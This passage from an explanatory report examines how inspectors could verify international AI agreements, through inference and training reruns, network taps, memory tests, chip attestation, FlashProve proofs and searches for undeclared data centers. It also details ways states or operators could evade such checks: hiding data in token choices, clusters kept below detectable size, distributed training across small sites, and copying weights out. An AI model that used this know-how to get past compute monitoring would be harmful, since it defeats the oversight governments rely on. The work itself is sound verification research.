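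The differences rarely change a reply. But when two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference can change which one the model outputs, and the rest of the text then diverges.

An inspectorate can deal with this by allowing some tolerance. A checker who has the random seed can work out which token the model should have picked at each point and which others were close. Rinberg and colleagues designed this test to catch people smuggling data out in a model's replies, and they note that a very unlikely token is highly suspicious once the seed is known. But any tolerance leaves some room for cheating. The operator might serve a slightly altered model, or hide a little data in the choices between close tokens.

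The alternative is to demand an exact match. Cankaya argues that a checker can reproduce inference exactly if it knows the type of chip, the weights, the software versions, how the operator split the model across chips, and how many requests each chip handled together. Only the last changes from moment to moment, and the operator can log it as a single number. Cankaya has reproduced inference exactly for Qwen3 4B, a small language model, using a program that imitates the chip's order of addition. The program is a proof of concept and isn't built for speed.

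One reader of the draft objected that a single unpredictable component would stop the results from matching, and that any software update could introduce one. If this made monitored chips much harder to use, operators would move serious work, honest or not, to unmonitored chips. Cankaya replied that common inference software already gives the same result under the same conditions, and that developers want this because it makes reinforcement learning more stable. The reader conceded the point for inference but not for training.

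### Rerunning a training run

Checking AI work by repeating it was first proposed for training. In 2021, Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", in which a model's developer saves copies of its weights during training and a checker repeats some of the steps between them. Other researchers soon showed that someone could forge such a record with less work than training takes, by exploiting the checker's tolerance for small differences between the original and repeated results.

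Shavit's 2023 proposal applied the approach to treaties. The operator would hand over a transcript of the training run, with its data, settings and intermediate weights, and inspectors would check it against records saved by randomly chosen chips. In the same year, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud added a way to test whether the declared data was used at the declared point in training. It works because a model in training fits the examples it has just seen slightly better than others.

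Training is harder to reproduce than inference because each step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small rounding differences can grow over thousands of steps. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed these differences by calculating with extra digits and recording how to round close cases. They got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip, but their largest model had 117 million weights, thousands of times fewer than the models an agreement would cover. Cankaya describes a later system, Verde, that gets identical results from different Nvidia chips by fixing the order of additions, though the tests Cankaya mentions were of inference.

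The other difficulty is the size of each check. In the earlier example, an 87-day run on 20,000 chips trains a model with 500 billion weights. If every hour the operator saves everything needed to resume the run, at about 6 terabytes a copy, the copies total 12.5 petabytes. The inspector picks an hour at random. A trusted cluster loads the state saved at the start of that hour, processes the same data in the same order, and compares the result with the next saved state. A cluster of 1,000 chips takes 20 hours to check that one hour.

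If the operator falsified a tenth of the hours, the inspector would need to check 29 hours to have a 95% chance of catching it, which would occupy the trusted cluster for about 24 days. Saving a copy every ten minutes would cut this to four days but take 75 petabytes of storage. Even the 24-day check repeats only 1.4% of the run's computation. Recomputing training is therefore demanding but not prohibitive, provided that the arithmetic can be made to match at full scale.

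A match would let the inspector calculate the declared run's FLOP instead of relying on the operator's figure. But the inspector can't repeat a run that was never logged, because it has no transcript. In May 2026, the summary of the *AViD Workshop 2026* still listed evidence about training, such as how much computation a run used, as a direction for future research. By then, Roy Rinberg had a prototype for rerunning inference that dealt with the rounding problem.

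### A machine that both sides can accept

The cluster that reruns the work needs the weights, the code, the training data and the customers' prompts, which are nearly all of a company's secrets, so it would have to stay in the operator's building with no connection to the outside. But the operator and the inspectors would each distrust a cluster that the other had built.

Inspecting the inside of the chips won't settle what a workload computed, because researchers have made sabotaged chips whose wiring looks normal even under an electron microscope. Cankaya notes that nuclear arms control specialists spent three decades trying to build electronics that rival countries could both trust, and succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

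Cankaya's design uses three small clusters from different suppliers, so it doesn't need a shared trusted machine. The operator's government trusts one cluster, the inspecting government trusts another, and a third party trusts the last. All three receive the same records and do the same rerun. Their answers have to agree before anything leaves the room, and both governments see the same message. If the replies match, the message only needs to confirm which records the clusters checked.

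Each government can also use fast commercial chips it doesn't trust, as long as the chips don't receive the operator's claimed result, which they could use to fake a match. A small, simple device stores that result, sends only the inputs to the fast chip, and compares the chip's output with the claimed result.

This arrangement has a nuclear precedent. Arms control researchers built a system called CIVET that analyzes the radiation from a warhead and shows inspectors only whether the warhead passed, because the full measurement would reveal its design.

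Some information could still leak. If a cluster were rigged to give a wrong answer, its owner could learn one bit, a yes or a no, about the secret data from the resulting alarm. Cankaya would set a limit on wrong answers in advance and investigate any cluster that exceeded it. The room might need only three server racks, so guarding it closely is more realistic than guarding a whole data center that closely.

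Cankaya's goal is equipment that fits existing data centers, costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors (ideally less than 1%), and takes weeks or months to deploy. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) gives a longer but still fairly optimistic timeline, estimating that governments could verify rules for data centers within a few years if they made a serious effort and installed special verification hardware.

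### What network traffic reveals

Network taps copy the data passing through a cable. Stock exchanges and phone companies already use them. On an optical cable, a tap can be as simple as two glass fibers fused together so that some of the light goes down each. An inspector can check this kind of tap under a microscope.

In Cankaya's system, the tap hashes everything that enters or leaves a group of chips and sends only the hashes to the inspecting government, while the operator keeps the data. Later, the inspectors pick some hashes at random, the operator produces the data behind them, and the guarded clusters rerun the work that supposedly generated it. The tap gives the inspectors a record that doesn't come from the operator's log. If a hash has no matching data, or the logged work can't explain the traffic, the operator has failed the test or at least has to answer questions.

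A tap on the cables leading out of the building or out of a group of chips records prompts, replies, files, and the commands that start and stop jobs. The cables between chips carry intermediate numbers that mean little by themselves. The volume of data there is far greater, and a tap would be expensive. Cankaya would mainly watch the cables leading out of pods, which are groups of a few hundred chips. Each pod can serve a model without help from other pods.

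This works better for inference than for training, because a large training run has to move much more data between pods. The network speed limits that Scher and colleagues propose rely on the same difference. Suppose a pod of 256 chips serves half a million tokens a second, at four bytes each. That is 2 megabytes of text a second. An agreement could limit the pod's outer cable to ten times that, or 20 megabytes a second.

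If the operator secretly trained a trillion-weight model across several pods, each pod would have to send about 2 terabytes every time the pods combined their corrections. Each transfer would take 28 hours at the permitted speed, so a run of 300,000 steps that combined corrections at every step would last more than 900 years.

Better algorithms would weaken the limit. The transfers would take about 1.9 years if the pods combined their corrections only once every 500 steps, and about 69 days if the operator also compressed the data to a tenth of its size. Both changes may make training less effective. A single pod could also train a model with no outside traffic. At the speeds used earlier, it would need about three years to reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, but only 113 days to reach the 10²⁴ limit in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues.

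A blog post titled *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* proposes further measures. One is to wipe the chips' memory every few minutes, to erase newly trained weights before the operator can finish sending them to the chips that run the model. Another is to rerun enough of the outgoing text to leave less than 0.01% of it available for hidden data. The author thinks any one of the proposed measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and guesses developing new algorithms would take at least a year.

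The text limit looks very effective by itself. If a site sends out a terabyte of text a day, 0.01% of that is 100 megabytes, and smuggling out a 2-terabyte model at that rate would take about 55 years. Frequent wiping looks less practical, since Cankaya estimates that wiping all the working memory in a pod would take tens of minutes.

Taps can expose some work that the operator never logged, which recomputation alone can't do. A secret job would cause unexplained traffic when it brought in data from outside its pod or sent out results, but not if it stayed entirely inside the pod. The operator might also try to get data past the tap by radio or through the power cables, so the pods would need shielding and sensors. These don't have to be perfect, because leaking 2 terabytes at a kilobit a second would take about 500 years.

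Taps on outer cables use familiar technology, but nobody has yet shown that the whole system would withstand a hostile government. Cankaya has since added a note calling the draft outdated, partly because Cankaya now thinks less invasive ways to record the evidence are promising.

### Leaving no room for a second job

The inspectorate can also look for unlogged work by checking a chip's memory, since a secret job needs some of it. It sends the chip enough random data to fill all the memory that the declared work doesn't use, then asks for randomly chosen pieces and times the answers. If the operator has deleted some of the data to make space for a hidden model, it can't return those pieces, and if it has moved them to another machine, its answers arrive late.

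The timing gap is small but measurable in principle. By Cankaya's figures, a server reads from its own main memory in about 0.1 microseconds, while fetching data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Cankaya doesn't know of anyone who has told two servers apart this way over a network. The operator would also have to pause or rearrange its work for some of these tests. But the tests use random data, which contains no secrets, so they would reveal very little about the company's models.

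Mauricio Baker of the research organization RAND outlined a related proposal at the AViD workshop that uses memory tests as a foundation for working out what a data center is doing. The tests would be a valuable addition to recomputation because they cover listed chips whether or not the log is true. They can't detect a forbidden job that finished before the test.

### Attestation by the chip

Some chips can produce evidence of what they are running, a process called attestation. The manufacturer stores a secret key inside the chip. When the chip starts a job in a protected mode, known as confidential computing, it hashes the software and the model and uses the key to sign a report of the hashes. An inspector can use the manufacturer's public records to check that the signature came from a genuine chip, and compare the hashes with those of the approved software and model M.

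Attestation is attractive because nobody has to repeat the work and the inspector sees only hashes. Recent processors and some AI chips already offer it. If every listed chip had to send a signed report every few minutes, attestation could also expose unlogged work, since a chip running something else would either report the wrong hash or send no report.

According to the AViD summary, though, current versions are typically unsuitable for large-scale training or for running the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. They also offer limited protection against an attacker who can physically open the machine, and an operator has unsupervised access to its chips all year. With a single stolen key, the operator could sign false reports for any software.

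The larger problem is that inspectors have to trust the chip's manufacturer. A Chinese inspector would have to believe that an American company had put no hidden weakness in its chips and had never given a key to the US government. An American inspector would have the same worry about a Chinese chip. Attestation is much easier to accept between a cloud company and its customers than between rival states.

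Ansari (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about a wider set of tools in *Beyond Training*, which rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules on inference. Ansari found that the technology behind 15 of them was already in commercial use, but that none was adequate when a highly capable state was running the model. An inspectorate therefore shouldn't rely on attestation alone, though it can still be useful in a treaty because forging signed reports takes more effort than editing a log.

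### What FlashProve proves

A cryptographic proof could replace both the trusted machine and the trusted manufacturer. The operator first publishes a commitment to the model's weights, a kind of fingerprint. It then expresses the model's calculation as an enormous set of equations that all hold only if the reply is correct. From these it produces a short proof, which an inspector can check without repeating the calculation or seeing the weights. A false reply would have practically no chance of passing. This kind of proof is called a zkSNARK. The "zk" stands for "zero knowledge", because the proof reveals only that the reply is correct.

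Until recently, such proofs were far too slow for large models. According to the AViD summary, producing them had historically taken many orders of magnitude (factors of ten) longer than the inference itself. In November 2026, the AI company Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype built with researchers at several universities and companies. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) presents it as a way for a provider to commit to a model and then prove that the model produced each response. The paper adds that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules to slow AI development.

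The team tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open model from Meta with 400 billion weights, of which it uses about 17 billion for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one Nvidia H100 can prove about 110 tokens a second. The proof for a request of 1,024 tokens is about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in about 17 seconds. Committing to the weights takes 39 minutes, but the operator does this only once for about 16 million requests.

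Proving a model's output with FlashProve took about 72 times as much chip time as running the model on average, and 94 times under the heaviest load. It is still much faster than the only earlier proof for the same model, which took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you*. FlashProve needs about nine seconds.

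An overhead of 70 to 95 times rules out proving every reply, since a site with 100,000 busy chips would need at least 7 million more. But an inspectorate needs only a random sample. At 110 tokens a second, a single H100 could produce 3,000 proofs in under eight hours. Cankaya had calculated that if 100 chips in a fleet of 200,000 produced proofs with an older system, a day without a failure would show with 95% confidence that less than 0.028% of the logged requests broke the rules. At FlashProve's speed, two chips could produce that many proofs, for a much larger model. Proofs therefore now look like a serious alternative to the guarded room, and Cankaya says in a later note that they are closer to being usable than the draft assumed.

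Anthropic calls the work "intermediate progress", and some basic work remains. The team used Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs, to show that its protocol is secure. But Pogorelec reports that the paper, the Lean version and the program people run may not fully match, and someone has to compare them by hand. The program that generates the proofs has not been formally checked. A mistake in it shouldn't let a false proof pass, because the inspector checks proofs with a separate program, but it might leak information about the weights.

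Cankaya raises two more problems with proof systems in general. First, these systems work with whole numbers, while AI chips use rounded fractions, so the proved calculation may differ slightly from the one that produced the original reply. Second, standard systems hide the model's weights but require the operator to reveal its architecture, the plan of how its layers fit together. That didn't matter for Llama 4 Maverick, whose architecture is public, but many companies keep their models' architectures secret.

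Like recomputation, a proof covers only the work that someone submits. FlashProve could show that model M wrote every reply an inspector selected, even while chips in the next hall trained another model. Lifland argues that this problem affects nearly every limit on AI research, because the obvious way to evade such a limit is to use chips that nobody effectively monitors.

### Whether to begin with inference alone

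Checking inference is closer to working than checking training, and some people want governments to start there. The best-known such plan, *AI 2040: Plan A* from the research group AI Futures Project, recommends verifying inference first and training later. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the plan as an ambitious proposal for an international effort to control the pace of AI development.

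In the first stage, monitored chips could run only permitted models and couldn't train at all. Any training would be a violation, so inspectors wouldn't have to measure the size of a training run or decide what belonged to it. Companies also have their own reasons to develop the tools. The AViD summary points out that proof of which model is running would help them detect tampering by an insider or a hacker. Cankaya also thinks it probably makes sense to start with inference and to audit finished models until inspectors can verify training.

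In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) warns against staking most of the technical and political effort on this approach. Lui writes that verifying training is probably harder, but would allow some training to continue under agreed limits. Lui doesn't oppose work on inference or propose putting everything into training instead.

That difference could decide how long an agreement lasts. Governments might accept a complete halt to training for a few months, but companies would later want to fix faults in their models, and researchers would want to train safer ones. If nobody could verify limited training runs by then, governments would have to either keep the ban or allow training they couldn't check. If the agreement instead permitted large runs that operators declared, inference checks wouldn't show whether the declarations were correct.

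*Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, makes a similar point about data centers as a whole. A treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting them down, and verification tools would let them switch back on. Tools for verifying inference would allow services for customers to resume, but permitted training would have to wait for separate tools.

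Reinforcement learning blurs the division between training and inference. A permitted model can generate millions of attempts at a programming task, and every attempt will pass an inference check. If the operator transfers them out of the data center, it can use them to train a new model on unmonitored chips. An inference-only agreement therefore depends heavily on limiting outgoing data and finding undeclared sites.

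Governments may also have less time than it appears to develop something better. The blog post on slowing training estimates that its measures would take about a year to install and then hold for at least another year, which would give governments two years. But the second year depends on AI not rapidly speeding up the search for ways around the measures, which isn't a safe assumption for an agreement made because AI research was moving too fast.

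Installing inference checks first still seems right, since they are closer to ready and useful even without a treaty. Lui's caution is compatible with that order. Engineers have proved that replies came from a model with 400 billion weights, while the exact training reruns described above only reached models with 117 million. Work on training checks therefore needs to start well before an agreement depends on them.

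### Which claims an inspector could check

In this table, "today" means that the method exists and the operator cooperates. It doesn't mean that an inspectorate could use the method across a hostile country's data centers.

| Claim | Could an inspector check it? | How, or why not |
|---|---|---|
| This saved model is the one the operator committed to last month | Today | Compare it with the hash the inspectorate already holds |
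| Model M produced a random sample of the logged replies | Today, with prototypes | Rerun the sample, or ask for proofs if the software supports the model |
| This chip loaded the approved software | Today, if the inspector trusts the manufacturer | Check the chip's signed report |
| This training run used the declared data and number of FLOP | After development | Rerun random segments, once the arithmetic matches at full scale |
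| Logged work explains all the traffic leaving these chips | After development | Tap the outer cables, shield the pods and rerun a sample |
| These chips had no room for a second job during the test | After development | Fill the spare memory and time the answers |
| This cluster served only model M all week | After development | Combine reruns or proofs with taps and frequent memory tests |
| An unrecorded job last month was harmless | No | The chips have overwritten their memory, and there is nothing to rerun |
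| Nobody used a reply for a forbidden purpose after it left the site | No | The computation is the same whatever the reader does with it |
| Chips missing from the inventory did no forbidden work | Not with these methods | Inspectors have to find the chips first |

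## Looking for data centers that were not declared

Inspectors can't search every building in a country for undeclared data centers, so they need a reason to pick a particular one.

### How a suspicion forms

The IAEA works from a detailed account of how a state could make material for a bomb. For each step, such as converting or enriching uranium, its experts have listed the equipment, materials and by-products that could reveal it. Analysts look for these signs by comparing the state's reports with inspectors' findings and outside sources, such as trade records and tips from other governments.

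A single sign rarely proves much. An institute might publish a paper on fast-spinning rotors, and a company at the same address might import special steel, and both could be innocent. But if the state has declared no nuclear work there, and satellite images show a new double fence, the IAEA has reason to question the state. Swipe samples and satellite photographs together led it to question North Korea.

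Tips are the most awkward kind of information, because the government that supplies one may be mistaken or may want to embarrass a rival. The IAEA can check some tips itself; the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the agency has its own team of image analysts.

An AI inspectorate could make a similar, short list of signs: chips, electricity, cooling, construction and staff. It could combine the signs to narrow a search. Suppose a country has 100,000 buildings large enough for a useful cluster, and one of them contains an undeclared cluster. If an image-recognition program flags that building and 1% of the others, about 1,000 remain. If a tenth of those draw the same amount of electricity day and night, about 100 remain, and if one in 20 of those recently received a lot of computer equipment, about five remain. Inspectors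 could reasonably ask about five buildings. But this works only if the signs are independent. A state could explain both the cooling and the electricity use by falsely registering its data center as a frozen-food warehouse.

### How much power a hidden cluster needs

How visible a cluster is depends mostly on its power, because the electricity has to come in and the heat has to get out. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains how Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the growth of AI, converts between chips and power. Its figures lead to this estimate:

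site power = chips × power of one chip × 1.74 × 1.3

The 1.74 covers the rest of the servers and other computing equipment. The 1.3 covers cooling and electrical losses, and comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*. Nvidia's B200, a recent AI chip, draws up to about 1.2 kilowatts, so each one adds about 2.7 kilowatts to the site's demand. (The imaginary site used earlier has slower chips that need 1.2 kilowatts each, including cooling.)

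| B200 chips | Site power | American homes using as much | Likely appearance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.7 MW | 2,700 | An ordinary commercial building with chillers like a hospital's |
| 10,000 | 27 MW | 27,000 | A building with an unusually large cooling plant and rows of generators |
| 100,000 | 270 MW | 270,000 | A campus with its own substation and high-voltage lines |

Even the largest of these would be modest by 2026 standards. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity at one site has doubled every seven months since August 2024, while the record for power has doubled every ten months. The largest site is SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of its computing capacity, and 100,000 B200s would have about a fifth.

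A hidden cluster of Huawei's chips would be easier to find than a cluster of B200s with the same computing capacity, because it would need more power. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that the site has as much computing capacity as 81,000 H100s and needs 170 MW for its computing equipment. That is about two and a half times as much power as B200s would need for the same capacity.

### What satellites can see

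Epoch AI looks for three features that together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse or factory: cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators, and a substation. But it usually has a lead on where to search. For example, after reading that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, its researchers searched images of the county and recognized the buildings from an Amazon site they had already studied in Indiana.

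The Federation of American Scientists report concludes that visible-light images are good for following construction at known sites but poorly suited to finding unknown ones. The report covers data centers of at least 50 to 100 MW and warns that smaller ones may be inside existing buildings with no distinctive exterior features.

The most specific published limit is lower, but it comes from a small test. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, report that an image classifier built by Joshua Clymer recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below that size. By the estimate above, 10 MW would run about 3,700 B200s. Four misses are too few to locate the limit exactly, and Koopmanschap and Barten say smaller sites may be detectable with more effort.

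Cooling is a reason to expect a limit around that size. Large cooling towers make economic sense only above about 5 to 10 MW. A 10 MW cluster fits in about 2,000 square meters, and only 3% of American commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower, so a row of towers on such a building looks unusual. A 1 MW cluster can use air-cooled chillers, which are also common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-meter shipping container with ordinary air conditioning.

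Even some much larger sites lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centers have no obvious fans outside, yet Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more tightly, but a state trying to hide a cluster could accept the extra cost of spacing them out.

A limit measured in megawatts also becomes less useful over time. Scher and Thiergart cite 2024 estimates that each year, better training methods cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three, and chips do about 1.6 times as much work per watt. If both trends continued, a training run that needs 100 MW today would need about 21 MW next year and 4 MW the year after.

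Infrared images can help show whether a building is in use. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, describes a 50 MW building that was supposed to have been running since October 2025. Thermal images from March 2026 showed no heat from it, but this tested a claim about a building that was already known. A newer satellite, HotSat-2, can pick out warm areas only 3.5 meters across, but no one seems to have published a measurement of the smallest data center that infrared images can find.

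Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) calculated in *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* that the heat from a seabed data center with 100,000 H100s, about 150 to 200 MW, would be indistinguishable from natural variation in the sea's surface temperature except in shallow or calm water. Underwater microphones might detect the hum of its transformers from 5 to 20 km away, but ships and wind farms make noise at the same frequencies.

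Building and repairing such a site would be much harder to hide. Only about 60 ships in the world can lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those can handle the power cables it would need. Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days when it trained a model on 16,384 H100s. Many common faults require someone to unplug and clean a connector by hand. Teague and colleagues think a state would find it easier to use a mine or an ordinary industrial building, where technicians can come and go without attracting attention. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s. Neither study measured how often a search would find such a site.

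### Electricity, permits and purchases

A power company knows which of its customers draw 27 MW day and night. A list of them would help an inspectorate find undeclared data centers, but smelters, chemical plants and cryptocurrency mines would be on it too. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency sites, the largest of which can draw up to 500 MW. If the threshold were 1 MW, the list would also include large hospitals and cold stores. The inspectorate would need the power company's cooperation to get the list, and a government hiding a data center could tell the company to refuse.

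The cables are harder to conceal. Scher and colleagues point out that even public satellite images show the transmission lines that feed aluminum smelters and other sites with similar power needs. A state could avoid the grid by generating its own power, but generators can be conspicuous. In April 2025, aerial photographs showed 35 gas turbines at xAI's Colossus site in Memphis, where the company had permits for 15. Naval reactors would be less obvious, and many produce enough electricity for 10,000 B200s.

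Construction records can help inspectors find undeclared data centers when the companies building them still obtain the required permits. In the United States, a data center with diesel generators usually needs an air-quality permit, which lists the number and capacity of the generators, and the application may include the site plan. These records are less reliable when a government is hiding the data center, because it would also control the permit office.

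A country hiding a data center does not control all the records of it, because some belong to foreign companies. *AML for AI as a verification mechanism*, a LessWrong post that borrows ideas from anti-money-laundering work, suggests looking for shipments of server equipment, orders split between several buyers, new shell companies and unusual hiring. A supplier's delivery records could give inspectors an address, but a smuggler would probably use a false one.

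Sales records also show roughly how many chips are missing. Epoch AI estimates that companies had produced 20.2 million of the chips used for advanced AI, and it could link 15.7 million of them to an owner. Koopmanschap and Barten think most of the rest are traceable too, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. That is only a loose limit on hidden computing power, because if one state had all of those chips and they were as fast as the ones at the imaginary site, it could reach the European threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP in about seven hours.

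An open database of the kind Krawec proposes could bring these records together. Epoch AI's database, a similar effort, covered an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a plausible range of 30% to 79%. It mostly covers the United States, and Epoch AI warns that sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount. Outsiders may therefore have located less than half of the total, even when most owners aren't trying to hide.

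### People who know about the site

A secret data center needs builders, electricians, technicians and researchers, and any of them might reveal it. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes six main ways to verify an agreement. Three depend on people: programs that protect and reward whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence work. The paper treats satellite images and public records only as supplements.

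Whistleblower programs need no new technology, and they work better when more people know about the undeclared data center. Suppose each person has a 0.1% chance of reporting it in a given year. With 5,000 people involved, the chance that everyone stays silent is 0.999⁵⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.7%. With 20 people, it is 98%. At a small site, the number who understand what the machines are doing could easily be below 20. A state can also make reports less likely by choosing loyal staff, telling most of them very little and threatening their families.

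### Training spread over many small sites

A state can split the chips for a training run between several buildings. In a family of methods called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model on a different part of the data. After a set number of steps, the sites exchange summaries of how their weights have changed, combine them and continue. Each site needs an internet connection and enough memory for a copy of the model, or for part of one if several sites share a copy.

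A slow connection can be enough to send a model's updates. If a model has 160 billion weights and each change takes up two bytes, an uncompressed update is 320 gigabytes. Sending it at 100 megabits per second, a common speed for a home connection, takes about seven hours. Compressing the update 150-fold cuts the time to about three minutes.

In *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, Robi Rahman (2026) simulated training at that speed across sites that each had no more computing power than 16 H100s. This is the limit for unregistered sites in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues. Sixteen H100s and their cooling need about 20 kilowatts, far too little for a satellite to detect or a power company to notice. Each simulated run could take up to two years.

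| Size of run | Sites needed | Cost of hardware | Computation for an equally good model in one data center |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 2 | $1.6 million | 1.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 34 | $31 million | 6.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 4,706 | $3.8 billion | 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP |

The first column accounts for the computation lost by splitting up the work. The last column also accounts for the small memory at each site, which forces the developer to train a smaller model than would be ideal. At the largest size, the chips perform about 12 times as much computation as one well-planned data center would need for an equally good model. Splitting a run into very small pieces is inefficient, but for a smaller run a government could easily supply the extra computation.

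By 2026, no published training run over ordinary internet connections had reached these sizes. Rahman used results from one of the largest, Covenant-72B, to check the simulator. Participants in that run trained a model with 72 billion weights and compressed their updates 146-fold with almost no loss of quality. If they trained it on about a trillion tokens, the run took 4.3 × 10²³ FLOP, less than half the limit in the draft treaty. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes another run that trained a 12-billion-weight model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. AI companies have trained much larger models across several data centers, as Google did with Gemini Ultra, but over very fast private networks.

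A state could spread its chips across mid-sized data centers rather than using one large one or thousands of tiny ones. Scher and Thiergart give the example of 100,000 H100s divided among 20 sites. Each site would have 5,000 chips and draw about 6 MW, which is below the size at which Clymer's classifier worked. They think a determined government would still pay for the training run if this made it 30% more expensive.

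Finding one such site may not reveal the others, and Rahman warns that inspectors might be unable to prove that the site was part of a larger run. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has since changed its draft to make small sites less useful. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a cluster would now also need registration if its chips had more than 1,280 gigabytes of fast memory in total. Under the old rule, an operator could put 50 older A100 chips, with 4,000 gigabytes in total, at one site without registering it. MIRI estimates that the change would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites.

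MIRI also argues that such a run would need tens of thousands of sites and so many technicians that someone would report it. This is persuasive for the largest runs, but five times the 34 sites in the simulated 10²⁵ FLOP run is only 170. If those were scattered among a million shops and offices, 20 random challenge inspections, the most the draft allows in a year, would have about a 0.3% chance of finding one.

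Searching for buildings is therefore a poor defense against small sites. Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips from the factory, since only a few companies can make the most advanced ones. A state could then hide only chips it had before tracking began or smuggled later. But 34 sites with 16 chips each need only 544 chips, so even a small gap in the records would leave enough chips for a run of that size.

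### Checks while a data center is being built

Nuclear inspectors start checking a plant before it opens. The state sends them the design early, and they compare the drawings with the building as it goes up. In a plant that separates plutonium, an extra pipe could carry some of it past the measuring equipment, and nobody can see the pipe once workers have poured the concrete. Inspectors return during the plant's life to look for changes.

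Baker and colleagues include a similar check that data centers have no hidden rooms. Inspectors could follow every power cable, cooling pipe and network duct. They could also work out from the power supply how many chips a hall could run. If an operator declared 8,000 B200s for a hall with a 30 MW supply, inspectors could ask why the hall had enough power for 11,000. They could install their probes and network taps during the same visits, when the cables are still easy to reach.

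Satellites are also most useful at this stage. A large data center usually takes 18 to 30 months to plan and build, and the European Sentinel-2 satellites photograph most places about every five days. Analysts could therefore have more than 100 free images of a site by the time it opens, though clouds would spoil some. Sharper images of the foundations can suggest how many rows of racks the building will hold. Analysts can also use satellite images to detect false statements. In April 2025, a developer in the United Arab Emirates announced that the steel structures of its new data center in Ajman were complete, but an image taken 18 days earlier showed that it hadn't finished laying the foundations.

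Design checks would make it harder to hide a secret hall beside a declared one, as Iraq did at Al Tuwaitha. They are less useful for data centers that are already open, where inspectors would have to compare measurements inside and outside the building and look for missing space. Operators also replace chips and cooling equipment every few years, so one check wouldn't be enough. Design checks would also miss a state that secretly puts 1,000 chips in an old warehouse, because it would never have to submit a design.

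## What inspection cannot see because the output is information

Even if inspectors found every AI chip in a country, they couldn't tell how many copies of a trained model existed or who had them. A training run produces a file, which lacks most of the physical properties that nuclear accounting depends on.

### Why inspectors can account for plutonium

Plutonium has mass, so inspectors can weigh it. A material balance works because plutonium doesn't appear or vanish without a reason. Some of it decays, but at a known rate. The IAEA's glossary gives plutonium-241 as an example. If a store holds 300 kg of plutonium and a tenth of it is plutonium-241, about 1.4 kg will turn into americium within a year, and inspectors can allow for that in advance.

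Plutonium also takes time to make. A reactor produces very roughly a gram a day for each megawatt of heat, so a 25-megawatt reactor needs most of a year to produce 8 kg. Another 8 kg takes just as long, because a state can't copy the first batch.

Weights share only one of these properties, which is that the first copy takes a long time to make. A drive weighs the same with or without a model on it, for any practical purpose, and the file gives off no radiation. The material balance breaks down too. If an operator starts with one copy, sends it to another site and honestly records the shipment, the balance is:

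1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1

After shipping one copy, the operator still has one. If it hides the shipment, its accounts balance just as they would if it had sent nothing. Ansari lists this freedom to copy among the limits of the comparison with nuclear safeguards.

### A copy in 80 seconds

A model with a trillion weights takes up one terabyte if each weight is stored in one byte, a common way to save memory when running a finished model. It fits on a single drive. Over a link that carries 100 gigabits per second, sending it takes:

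8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹¹ bits per second = 80 seconds

If everyone who received the file passed it on once in each 80-second round, there would be 1,024 copies after ten rounds, or about 13 minutes.

No inventory can show how many copies of a model's weights exist, because copying them leaves the original unchanged. Changing a single weight slightly gives the file a different hash but has almost no effect on the model's answers, and an encrypted copy looks like random data. Inspectors who searched every drive in a building for a known hash would therefore find only unaltered, unencrypted copies. The hardware inventory that Krawec proposes covers storage but not weights. If weights were added, it would list only the files that the operator chose to declare.

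Instead of counting, inspectors could monitor what leaves the data center. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep weights inside, along with close monitoring of the data center itself. Brundage, in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, imagines inspectors making sure that nobody sneaks weights out on thumb drives. This could work for a new model that has never left the building. But limiting the speed of the cables wouldn't be enough. The limit of 20 megabytes a second could stretch a secret training run to centuries, but it would delay a one-terabyte copy by only 14 hours, so someone also has to check what the outgoing data is.

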